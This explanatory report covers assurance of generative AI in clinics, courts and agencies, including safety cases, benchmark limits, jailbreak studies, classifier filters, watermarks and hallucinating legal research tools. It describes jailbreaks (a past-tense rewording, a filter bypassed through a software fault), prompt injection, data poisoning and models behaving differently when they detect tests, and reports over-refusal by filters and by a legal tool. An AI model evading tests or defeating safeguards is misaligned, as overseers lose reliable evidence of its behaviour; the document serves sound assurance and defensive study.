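# Assuring Generative AI in High-Stakes Use

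## What it means to assure a generative model

A generative model is an AI model that produces new text, images, code or other content. The most widely used are large language models, which work mainly with text. Clinics, law offices and public agencies now use them for tasks in which a mistake can injure people or deprive them of their rights. Assuring such a system means using evidence and argument to build justified confidence that it is acceptably safe in a stated use. Good test scores are part of the evidence, but they can be misleading. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three language models released in 2024. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public who consulted them about the same scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5%.

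### Basic terms

A use is high-stakes when a wrong output can plausibly cause death, injury, loss of liberty or rights, or serious financial or public harm. Safety engineers analyse such a use by looking for hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If a chatbot sometimes gives a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller for a child, the wrong dose is the hazard. The risk depends on how often this happens, how far off the dose is and whether a pharmacist sees the answer first.

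Safety, in the narrow sense, concerns harm that arises without an attacker, such as when a model summarises a patient's notes and leaves out an allergy. Security concerns harm that an attacker causes, for instance by hiding an instruction in an email that the model will read. Much writing on AI uses "safety" for both, but they require different evidence. Testers can estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong by sampling it. An attacker searches for the one input in a million that works and then sends it every time, so an average failure rate is a poor measure of security.

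A safeguard is any measure that prevents, catches or limits harm, whether in the model, the software around it or the people who use it. Training a model to refuse certain requests is one safeguard, and the pharmacist is another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, finds no combination of safeguards that is perfectly reliable. Organisations therefore tend to use several, hoping that one will work where another fails.

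An evaluation tests a model or system under set conditions, usually before release. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists several reasons to treat these scores with caution: the test questions may have leaked into the training data, the benchmark may measure something other than the ability it is named for, and small changes in the wording of a prompt may change the result. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

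Assurance needs an argument from such scores to a claim about a particular use. *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), uses the word more loosely, for a family of techniques including assessments, audits and certification. It describes these techniques as still in their infancy for generative models.

### How engineers assure conventional software

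*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the older, demanding practice of assuring software whose failure could kill, such as the software in flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. Engineers start by identifying hazards and stating their assumptions about the environment in which the system will run. They change the design to remove or reduce each hazard, then repeat the analysis, because a remedy can itself fail. A fire suppression system, for example, might not go off. This process produces requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. A specification then defines how the software must behave to meet those requirements, and programmers write code to the specification.

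Engineers must then show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, and that the code is correct and complete with respect to the specification. They must also show innocuity, meaning that code no requirement called for, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm. With the syringe pump, an inspector should be able to trace a line of the control code back through the specification to a requirement, such as that the flow never exceeds the prescribed rate, and from there to the hazard of an overdose. Each link has its own evidence, and an assurance case, or safety case where safety is the concern, sets out the claims, the evidence and the argument that joins them.

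Testing alone would take too long to show that a system meets a safety target as strict as aviation's. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operational life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby work out as a rate no worse than about one in a billion per hour. If engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours of testing without a failure justify only 50% confidence in another *n* hours without one. Reaching the aviation target by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, which is some 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel.

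Knowledge of the design changes how much future operation engineers can predict from testing. If the requirements, specification and checks leave them 95% confident that the software contains no relevant fault, then under conservative Bayesian inference, *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Manufacturers can also build up confidence in stages. A new type might need a prediction covering only 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would support. The first year's record then helps to support the prediction for the second. This approach depends on the initial 95% confidence, which comes from understanding how the system works.

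### What a generative model lacks

Nobody writes a specification for a language model's answers. Its developer adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, then trains it further towards answers that people prefer. Bengio and colleagues observe that the mathematical objectives in this process capture only part of what developers intend, and that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. An inspector also cannot trace a weight back to a requirement, because none was written. The outputs are open-ended as well. An instrument can compare the quantity a pump delivers with a limit, but a chatbot can word the same medical advice in countless ways, some of which omit a crucial sentence, so even deciding whether an answer is correct takes judgement.

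The same input can also give different outputs, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text and the software usually draws one at random. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 200 runs on average, a benchmark that tries it once will miss the failure 99.5% of the time. A tester would need about 600 runs of that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, while a service that receives the prompt 10,000 times would produce about 50 dangerous answers on average. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that repeated sampling reveals differences between models that shallow testing does not show.

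A general-purpose model is also hard to assure because its hazards depend on how it is used, which its developer does not know. Engineers have faced a milder version of this problem when analysing a component without knowing what product it would go into. McDermid and colleagues recall an electric motor for cars that might drive one wheel, an axle or several wheels in combination; covering every arrangement proved harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has vastly more possible uses than a motor. Its generality also makes innocuity harder to show, because a clinic that uses a model to summarise patients' notes needs almost none of what the model can do, such as writing poems or computer code.

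Finally, the supplier can change the model. A law firm that uses a model over the internet may find that the version it tested in spring is no longer available by autumn. Conventional assurance concentrates scrutiny on the decision to deploy, and McDermid and colleagues contrast this with the much faster development cycles of general-purpose models. An update also interrupts the accumulation of operating experience, because the existing record comes from the earlier version. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* proposes that operators rerun repeated sampling at every version update to check for shifts in failure rates. This is sensible, though it can only find shifts on the prompts in the test.

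Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that near-complete understanding of machine learning is infeasible. They would rather trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure. But a component that must interpret free text to check it will often be another language model, which is hard to assure for much the same reason.

Aviation may be the wrong standard for generative AI. No doctor or lawyer works to one error in a billion hours, and for many tasks a rate of one serious error in a thousand answers, after human review, might be acceptable. Testing can verify a rate like that, but only if the tests sample the conditions of actual use, and the party that tests a model is often far from where people use it.

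### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues, who work on the assurance of autonomous systems at the University of York, divide the field according to this distance. Upstream safety concerns the model apart from any particular use, while downstream safety concerns a system in the setting where it is used.

| | Upstream safety | Downstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The developer of the model | Those who build the application and put it to use, under the regulator for their sector |
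| How they look for risk | By the model's capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | By the hazards of the stated use, with their causes and effects |
| Main safeguards | Further training, evaluations, attacks by friendly experts (red teaming), filters on inputs | Backup components of different design, parts built to high standards, human procedures |

The setting can change which safeguards matter. In a care home, a humanoid robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it has to limit the force it applies. The same robot in a factory mainly endangers the technicians who service it, and their best protection may be a switch that turns off its autonomy before they come near. In some evaluations, attackers get past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts, which looks very poor beside engineering targets of one unsafe failure in a million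 hours. McDermid and colleagues accept the contrast but add that the acceptable level of failure depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

Because control is divided, so is knowledge of the system. A model's developer knows what went into the training data and what went wrong in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues find that much of this never reaches outsiders. A hospital knows its patients, its records and its staff's habits, but cannot inspect the model's inner workings. McDermid and colleagues would like upstream evaluations to produce general descriptions of how models go wrong, which downstream engineers could translate into specific hazards in their own systems. They present this translation as research still to be done. For example, if a driving system performs badly on roads unlike those in its training data, engineers would need to work out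 whether moving it from France to Germany, or from the United States to Britain, would produce unsafe steering.

Regulators face the same division. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency would have to judge a model that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with risks outside shipping. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators could give sector regulators knowledge of the models themselves.

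### The gap between evaluated and deployed safety

Evaluated safety is how safe a system proves in tests, and deployed safety is how safe it proves in real use. The gap is the difference between the two. A system can be safer in use than in tests, since a mediocre model may do little harm where an attentive expert checks every answer. The dangerous case is when it is less safe in use than in tests. The gap arises through deployment conditions, which are any features of the setting that can change a model's behaviour, such as its instructions, the documents it receives, its tools and its users. The gap has five main causes.

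1. The inputs differ: test questions tend to be complete and well formed, while real ones may leave out the decisive fact or come in a language that the training data hardly covered.
2. The surrounding system differs, and this can matter a great deal: in *Mind the GAP* (2026), a test of six models with access to software tools, the wording of the standing instructions shifted safety in the use of those tools by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.
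3. People use the answers differently from the way the test assumes, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that human supervisors typically either ignore an automated system or trust it completely.
4. Attackers adapt, so a model that withstands every known attack on the day of the test may give way to a new one, even one as simple as putting a forbidden request into the past tense.
5. The model may behave differently when it detects a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

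Testers can reduce the first three differences by evaluating the model where it will be used, with the real documents, software and staff. This takes time and money, and the results may not apply to another hospital or a later version of the model. Attackers and test detection are harder to address. An attacker can study the finished system for as long as it is in service, and a model that recognises tests may pass many more of them without providing better evidence of how it behaves in use.

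## The 2023 workshop report and what became of its agenda

On 27 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Google hosted a one-day workshop on the security risks of generative AI, which it ran jointly with Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Participants discussed how attackers could use the technology, how security measures should change in response, and which current or emerging technologies could help in designing countermeasures. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) reports the findings. It lists the attacks and defences raised at the workshop, without ranking them. Its 23 authors state that the account is not comprehensive and is biased toward the views of the people who spoke and attended.

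The workshop report begins with the dual-use dilemma, in which the same technology can be used for good and harm. The industrial synthesis of ammonia, for example, gave farmers modern fertiliser but also led to chemical weapons in the First World War. Generative models let a fraudster write fluent phishing emails tailored to each victim's social media posts, and they make convincing fake images and video (deepfakes) cheap to produce. They can also write malicious code, and several models can split the planning, searching and execution of a cyberattack among them. Model-written answers overwhelmed the moderators of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and the site temporarily banned such answers.

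Barrett and colleagues treat the models' own weaknesses separately. A model may hallucinate, producing fluent text that is false or invented. When a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing, it made up six cases. Models are also unpredictable, and one that correctly answers "What is 6+7?" may get a true-or-false version of the same sum wrong. Developers train models on text from the internet, which now includes the output of earlier models, so errors and biases can pass into later ones. Attackers can also plant false material in training data. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published joint research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that this may be easier than researchers had believed.

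The 2023 workshop report presents these weaknesses mainly as openings for an attacker, but in high-stakes use they also cause harm when there is no attacker. No attacker was involved when the New York lawyer mistook ChatGPT for a search tool.

The report sets four goals for the following one or two years: finding suitable uses for watermarks and detectors of AI-generated content despite their flaws, measuring how well models analyse code, making generated code secure, and building a shared repository of attacks and defences. Its long-term goals include evaluation that reflects social context, rules on legal liability, and grounding, which means making a model's output follow from an identified, authoritative source. Barrett and colleagues also call for several lines of defence because they consider perfect protection extremely hard to achieve for models that do such complex tasks. The three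 they describe are training the model, filtering its inputs and outputs, and red teaming by friendly experts.

### Training the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is further training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. It relies on people's judgements because no formula captures what makes an answer helpful and safe, which depends on the context and on who is judging. A model trained this way can learn to refuse to help someone make a poison.

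Refusals learned in training give little protection against determined attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested one of Anthropic's models with jailbreaks, prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards, and it refused only 14% of them. More capable models do not resist attack much better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, finds that scores on a standard capability test account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

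Training is also easy to undo. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, can cheaply remove its refusals. Even well-meant changes can weaken them. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) warn in *Securing the Future of GenAI* that customising a model through further training may degrade its safety. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts therefore cannot assume that the developer's test results still hold.

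Developers train general values into a model. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generative AI Security* that each application also has its own security requirements, which suppliers cannot realistically anticipate. A hospital pharmacist may need to know the lethal dose of a drug, while there may be good reason for a public chatbot to withhold it.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter checks a model's inputs, outputs, or both. Zhu and colleagues expected simple rules, such as lists of banned phrases, to block many harmless requests and miss many disguised harmful ones, so they thought filters would need some intelligence. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters of this kind, since each is a language model.

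Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of permitted and forbidden content, which the researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised to add variety. They trained one classifier to judge the user's input and another to judge the output as it appears, so the second can stop a reply midway. If the threat changes, developers can revise the rules and generate new examples.

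With these filters, the system refused over 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on Anthropic's public service rose by 0.38 percentage points, and answering took 23.7% more computation. Anthropic had earlier invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. Those who took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total, and none obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused far more requests than the later filters, so the results from human attackers and the small rise in refusals are evidence about different systems.

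One participant did appear to succeed. The filter had flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments). Testing the filter alone would have missed that fault.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured robustness and refusals on the same system. They found that attackers could exploit filters that check inputs and outputs separately, so they built one that checks each reply together with its request. To reduce computation, they then added a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity and needs very little computation itself. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail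 an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Public traffic refused | Added computing cost (oldest design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

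The saving in cost is clear, but it is less certain that the newest design is more robust. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The count also depends on who attacks. Against the design with two successive filters, nobody in the prize programme found one method that got such detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

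A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals may be justified, but if fewer than one request in 4,000 seeks help with such weapons, most are mistakes. The mistakes probably affect toxicologists, who work close to the forbidden topics every day, more than people asking for recipes. A hospital's poisons unit would need to measure the rate on its own questions, since the average over all public traffic could be far too low.

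These filters also screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model's answer to a parent lists ten times the right dose of a painkiller for a child, it contains nothing the filters screen for. To catch that mistake, a filter would need a way to determine the right dose, and the hospital would then need evidence that the filter's medical information was reliable.

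### Red teaming

Barrett and colleagues wanted red teams to include a diverse group of experts and to simulate realistic attacks. Governments now do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it has tested. But the effort required has risen. In tests of two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours to break the second's.

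This progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute's red team, which Davies leads, needed about six hours to obtain hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder gives the same time for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying how well the final configuration held up. The published result therefore describes earlier safeguards than those the public received.

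Hours of expert work may also become a poor measure of difficulty as attacks are automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures robustness in money instead. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested, and the estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for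 some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

A safeguard that takes seven hours to break can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models give society time to prepare by delaying when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. That is a reasonable goal for a government, but a hospital's staff have little reason to spend seven hours extracting weapons advice from a tool for summarising notes. The hospital has more to fear from mistakes in ordinary use and from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

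When a red team finds nothing, the value of the result depends on who tried, for how long and with what tools. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore argue that a developer's statement that a model has passed red teaming is not enough. They propose standard tests and formal qualifications for testers, so that buyers can tell whether the testing covered their own use. Someone with experience of attacking video models may not be the right person to test a summariser of medical records.

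OpenAI has since extended monitoring and testing to harmful actions that a model might take without any user asking for them. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says it monitors the full record of the model's actions and reasoning inside the company and runs an evaluation that can block internal use. It also aims these measures at misuse.

### Watermarks and detectors

A developer watermarks text by slightly changing the probabilities with which the model picks each word, which leaves a pattern that a program can recognise. Other detectors don't need a watermark and look for statistical differences between human-written and model-written text. Barrett and colleagues report that one watermark detector recognised 97% of marked text when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. After a program had paraphrased the marked text five times, the detector recognised only 15%.

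This makes an accusation based on such a detector hard to defend. Suppose a court checks 10,000 witness statements, 500 of which come from a model that marks its output. If nobody has reworded those 500, the detector flags 485 of them and 95 of the genuine statements. If all 500 have been reworded, it flags only 75 of them and the same 95 genuine ones, so more than half of the accusations are false. Some detectors also make more mistakes with text by non-native English speakers, which would be a serious defect in an immigration office.

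There is a theoretical limit as well. The total variation distance, TV, measures how much two distributions of text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. For any detector, the share of model-written text that it catches (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of human text that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate, FPR) satisfy

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

If paraphrasing reduces the distance to 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text can catch at most 11% of the model's text. Barrett and colleagues expect the distance to shrink as models become better at imitating people.

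Detection has had more success with images. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested detectors on images from NVIDIA's image generator StyleGAN3. The researchers had no StyleGAN3 images to train on, yet their detectors scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. NVIDIA delayed the generator's release until the detectors were available. But attackers can remove watermarks from images too, and Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that no existing watermark works in all circumstances against a powerful adversary.

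They do supply the list of plausible uses that the first workshop had asked for. Developers could use watermarks to keep model-written text out of training data, since few people have a reason to remove them for that use. Watermarks could also work where attackers have no access to the detector, or to prove where a document came from. Removing a mark that proves origin does not help a forger, and some schemes provably prevent forgery by using a secret key to add the mark and a public key to check it. A court could therefore use a watermark to confirm that a document came from its own registry, although it could not infer from a missing watermark that a person wrote the text.

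### Secure code and a shared repository

Models trained on programming forums reproduce the insecure code posted there. Barrett and colleagues wanted developers to train models on a common set of secure coding practices and on feedback from compilers, which translate code into a form computers can run, so that programmers could use the generated code safely without being security experts. Zhu and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, still cite studies that found flaws in generated code, from simple mistakes to complex logic errors. They recommend teaching programmers about these flaws until better methods are available.

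Barrett and colleagues also complained that evidence of what models could do with code was anecdotal. Tests of models' ability to attack software have since become much more systematic. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time in 2025, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model could help to check generated code, but finding some flaws does not show that none remain. Engineers would still have to trace a syringe pump's code back to the requirements and show that anything else the code does is safe.

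The proposal for a shared repository came from a similar frustration with researchers publishing defences without testing them against the latest attacks. Barrett and colleagues wanted one place to find current attacks, and a service offering the best current defences. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, nearly provides part of this. It defines attacks that an advanced model should withstand with only the defences other developers already run. The UK AI Security Institute also offers open testing tools, which governments, companies and academics use.

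A complete public collection of attacks would also help attackers, and FAR.AI deliberately withheld some. Christodorescu and colleagues argue instead for sharing lessons from failures in real deployments. They compare this with cybersecurity, where a US centre began maintaining a repository of software vulnerabilities in 1988, but continuous exchange through a government body started only in 2021. An account of how a model went wrong in one hospital could be more useful to another hospital than a list of jailbreaks.

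### The distance between regulation and technical ability

Google hosted a second workshop in October 2023 for experts in policy and technology. They asked which policy questions mattered, how far training could make models safe, and how far anyone could detect AI-generated content. Christodorescu and colleagues found that lawmakers were demanding guarantees that engineers could not provide. The European Union's AI Act required labels on AI-generated content, and a US executive order then in force promoted watermarking, although attackers could remove the watermarks.

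China's draft rules for generative AI included such a demand, requiring that training data and outputs be guaranteed truthful. The final version of July 2023 dropped this requirement and covered only services open to the public. It excluded systems used inside healthcare or public administration, even though their mistakes could injure people or deprive them of their rights.

Legal liability is also hard to assign. Courts and regulators like to trace harm to a cause, but a harmful answer may come from the training data, later training by another company or the user's instructions, and the same input may not produce it again. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest more explainable models, technical standards and adaptable rules. They also report that the field has no clear metric for how well a model follows human intentions, so regulators cannot rank models on this. Even with such a metric,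 a model that satisfies one government may be unacceptable to another, because governments emphasise different aims.

The most practical suggestions concern the people and software around the model. Armed forces allow only qualified people to operate dangerous equipment, and also qualify whole units. An aircraft carrier must qualify to launch and recover jets, which tests whether the captain, deck crew and pilots can work together. Hospitals could likewise require doctors to qualify before using a language model to review medical records, and to renew the qualification as the technology changes. This would give patients someone accountable and address mistakes in use that model training cannot prevent. How well qualification would work with language models is unknown.

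For the software, Christodorescu and colleagues recommend more research on safeguards outside the model, because perfecting the model appears impossible. Zhu and colleagues, for example, say developers should not let a model spend money or disclose sensitive information until better defences exist. They admit that such limits are hard to set for an assistant that must handle open-ended requests, since nobody can list in advance all the data and tools it will need. A narrow use is easier to restrict, because a program that only summarises notes, for instance, doesn't need to send email.

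### How much evidence is enough

Barrett and colleagues list threats and defences, but they do not say how much evidence would justify using a model in a high-stakes setting. A hospital that adopted all three of their lines of defence might learn that its filter stops 95% of known attacks and refuses one request in 2,000, and that experts needed seven hours to get past it. The hospital could not tell from these figures how likely a patient is to receive a wrong dose, or what likelihood would be acceptable.

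Checking the defences more thoroughly would not supply the missing figure. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes how Google tests whether its security controls enforce its policies, using red teaming along with work on vulnerabilities, incidents and threats. These checks can reveal a broken filter, but they start from an existing policy, and a filter can enforce a weapons policy perfectly while the model gives dangerous medical advice.

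The hospital would have to decide what rate of serious errors it could tolerate in its own use, then test the whole system there. If it chose a limit of one serious error in 1,000 answers, it would need about 3,000 representative answers with no serious errors to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. Clinicians would have to check every answer, and they might have to start again if the model were replaced with a new version.

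## Legal research tools that promise sourced answers

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline, a New York lawyer submitted a filing that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge found that he and a colleague had acted in bad faith, and fined them $5,000. Legal publishers soon offered research tools designed to prevent this by having a language model answer from real statutes and court decisions. The cases these tools cite usually exist, but do not always support the answer.

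### Invented cases in court

The best-known public record of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions maintained by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It held 712 decisions from around the world in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, found that 885 of the American entries involved people representing themselves. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October.

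These numbers count decisions in which a court discussed the problem, including some that ended in a warning. They are not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI or how many fabrications go unnoticed. Part of the rise may come from judges and opponents checking citations more often.

Penalties vary widely. Among American entries that involve a lawyer and record a sum, Vaquill puts the median at $3,000 and the highest at just over $110,000. Clients can also lose their cases. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment, without a trial, against a company whose lawyer kept filing false citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in one of his briefs did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In October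 the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a Delaware magistrate judge sanctioned two more lawyers in November.

Some of the errors came from products sold to lawyers. Most American entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a legal product. These counts cannot show which tools are safer without data on how much lawyers use each one.

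### How grounding works

Barrett and colleagues propose testing grounding by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree that the text follows from the authoritative source. Which sources count as authoritative depends on the use. A health tool might use only selected medical journals, while a legal tool might draw on a database of court decisions.

Even a trusted legal database can contain an invented case. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake cases to his order as an example, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both added its full text. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the publishers removed the text within a few days and showed the case only as an image. Until then, a tool that searched either database could have based an answer on the fake case.

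Barrett and colleagues describe several ways to ground an answer in sources. In one, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for documents relevant to the question, often by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, and adds the best matches to the prompt. The developer also instructs the model to use only those documents. As in an open-book exam, the model can then copy the year of an obscure decision from the record instead of guessing it from training. But the model may not follow the instruction. If the documents describe an exception to a rule, for example, it may still give the general rule because that was far more common in its training data.

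An entailment check tests the answer after it is generated. A separate model checks whether the source entails each claim, meaning that a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. Barrett and colleagues report that this works better than measuring how similar the two texts are. Similarity is a poor guide in law, where "the contract is enforceable" and "the contract is not enforceable" differ by one word.

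If a claim fails the check, software can send it back to the language model with the passage that undermines it and prompt the model to correct it. The corrected claim also needs checking because the model may introduce a new mistake. Developers can also train a model to base its answers on its sources, but it may then do little more than quote them word for word.

### Checking one legal sentence

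*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study, records false output from one of Westlaw's AI tools. It contained the claim that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. This matters because the amount a convicted borrower must repay depends on what the lender has already recovered. A full grounding check would have four steps.

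1. The software isolates the claim that receiving the collateral counts as getting back part of the money, and notes that *Robers* is the stated source.
2. It turns the claim into a search query and retrieves the relevant passage of the decision. There the Court explains that the "property returned" means the property the banks lost, not the collateral.
3. The entailment model compares the two and finds that the passage contradicts the claim.
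4. The language model receives the claim and the passage, and rewrites the sentence to say that receiving the collateral does not count as getting back part of the loan money. The software then checks the new sentence against the same passage.

The result depends on the second step. Judges usually set out the arguments they reject, sometimes at length. If the search returned a passage that summarised the losing side's argument, the entailment model might mark the false sentence as supported.

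### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues tested publishers' claims about their legal research tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for these claims or much detail about how its tools worked.

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them before the test, so that they could not choose questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from preparation material for the bar exam. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no access to documents.

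They then scored every answer by hand. An answer was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It was accurate if it was correct and properly sourced, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims. Another scorer rescored 48 of the answers without seeing the original scores and agreed on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
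|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Magesh and colleagues' 2025 journal version gives the same range of hallucination rates, 17% to 33%. With 202 questions, sampling error alone is about ±5 percentage points on the lower figure. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, which suggests that retrieval helps. Ask Practical Law AI kept its overall rate down mainly by leaving questions unanswered. The last column shows that when it gave a complete answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

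Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at Westlaw's length, so length explains only part of the difference. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the search had returned relevant documents. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis, contributing to 47% of its hallucinated answers, so better search would probably help Lexis more than Westlaw.

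These results describe products from the spring of 2024. The researchers noticed answers changing even during the test, and LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before they updated their paper that June. The figures are too old to use for choosing a product in late 2026, but they remain good evidence that a tool can retrieve real legal documents and still give many false answers.

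### The vendors' replies and a newer test

The first version of the study left out Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The only Thomson Reuters product it covered was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by the company's own lawyers and not the general body of case law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" claim was about Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had not tested. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson called that product "the right tool for this work". After the company granted access, the researchers found that Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also answered far more of the questions.

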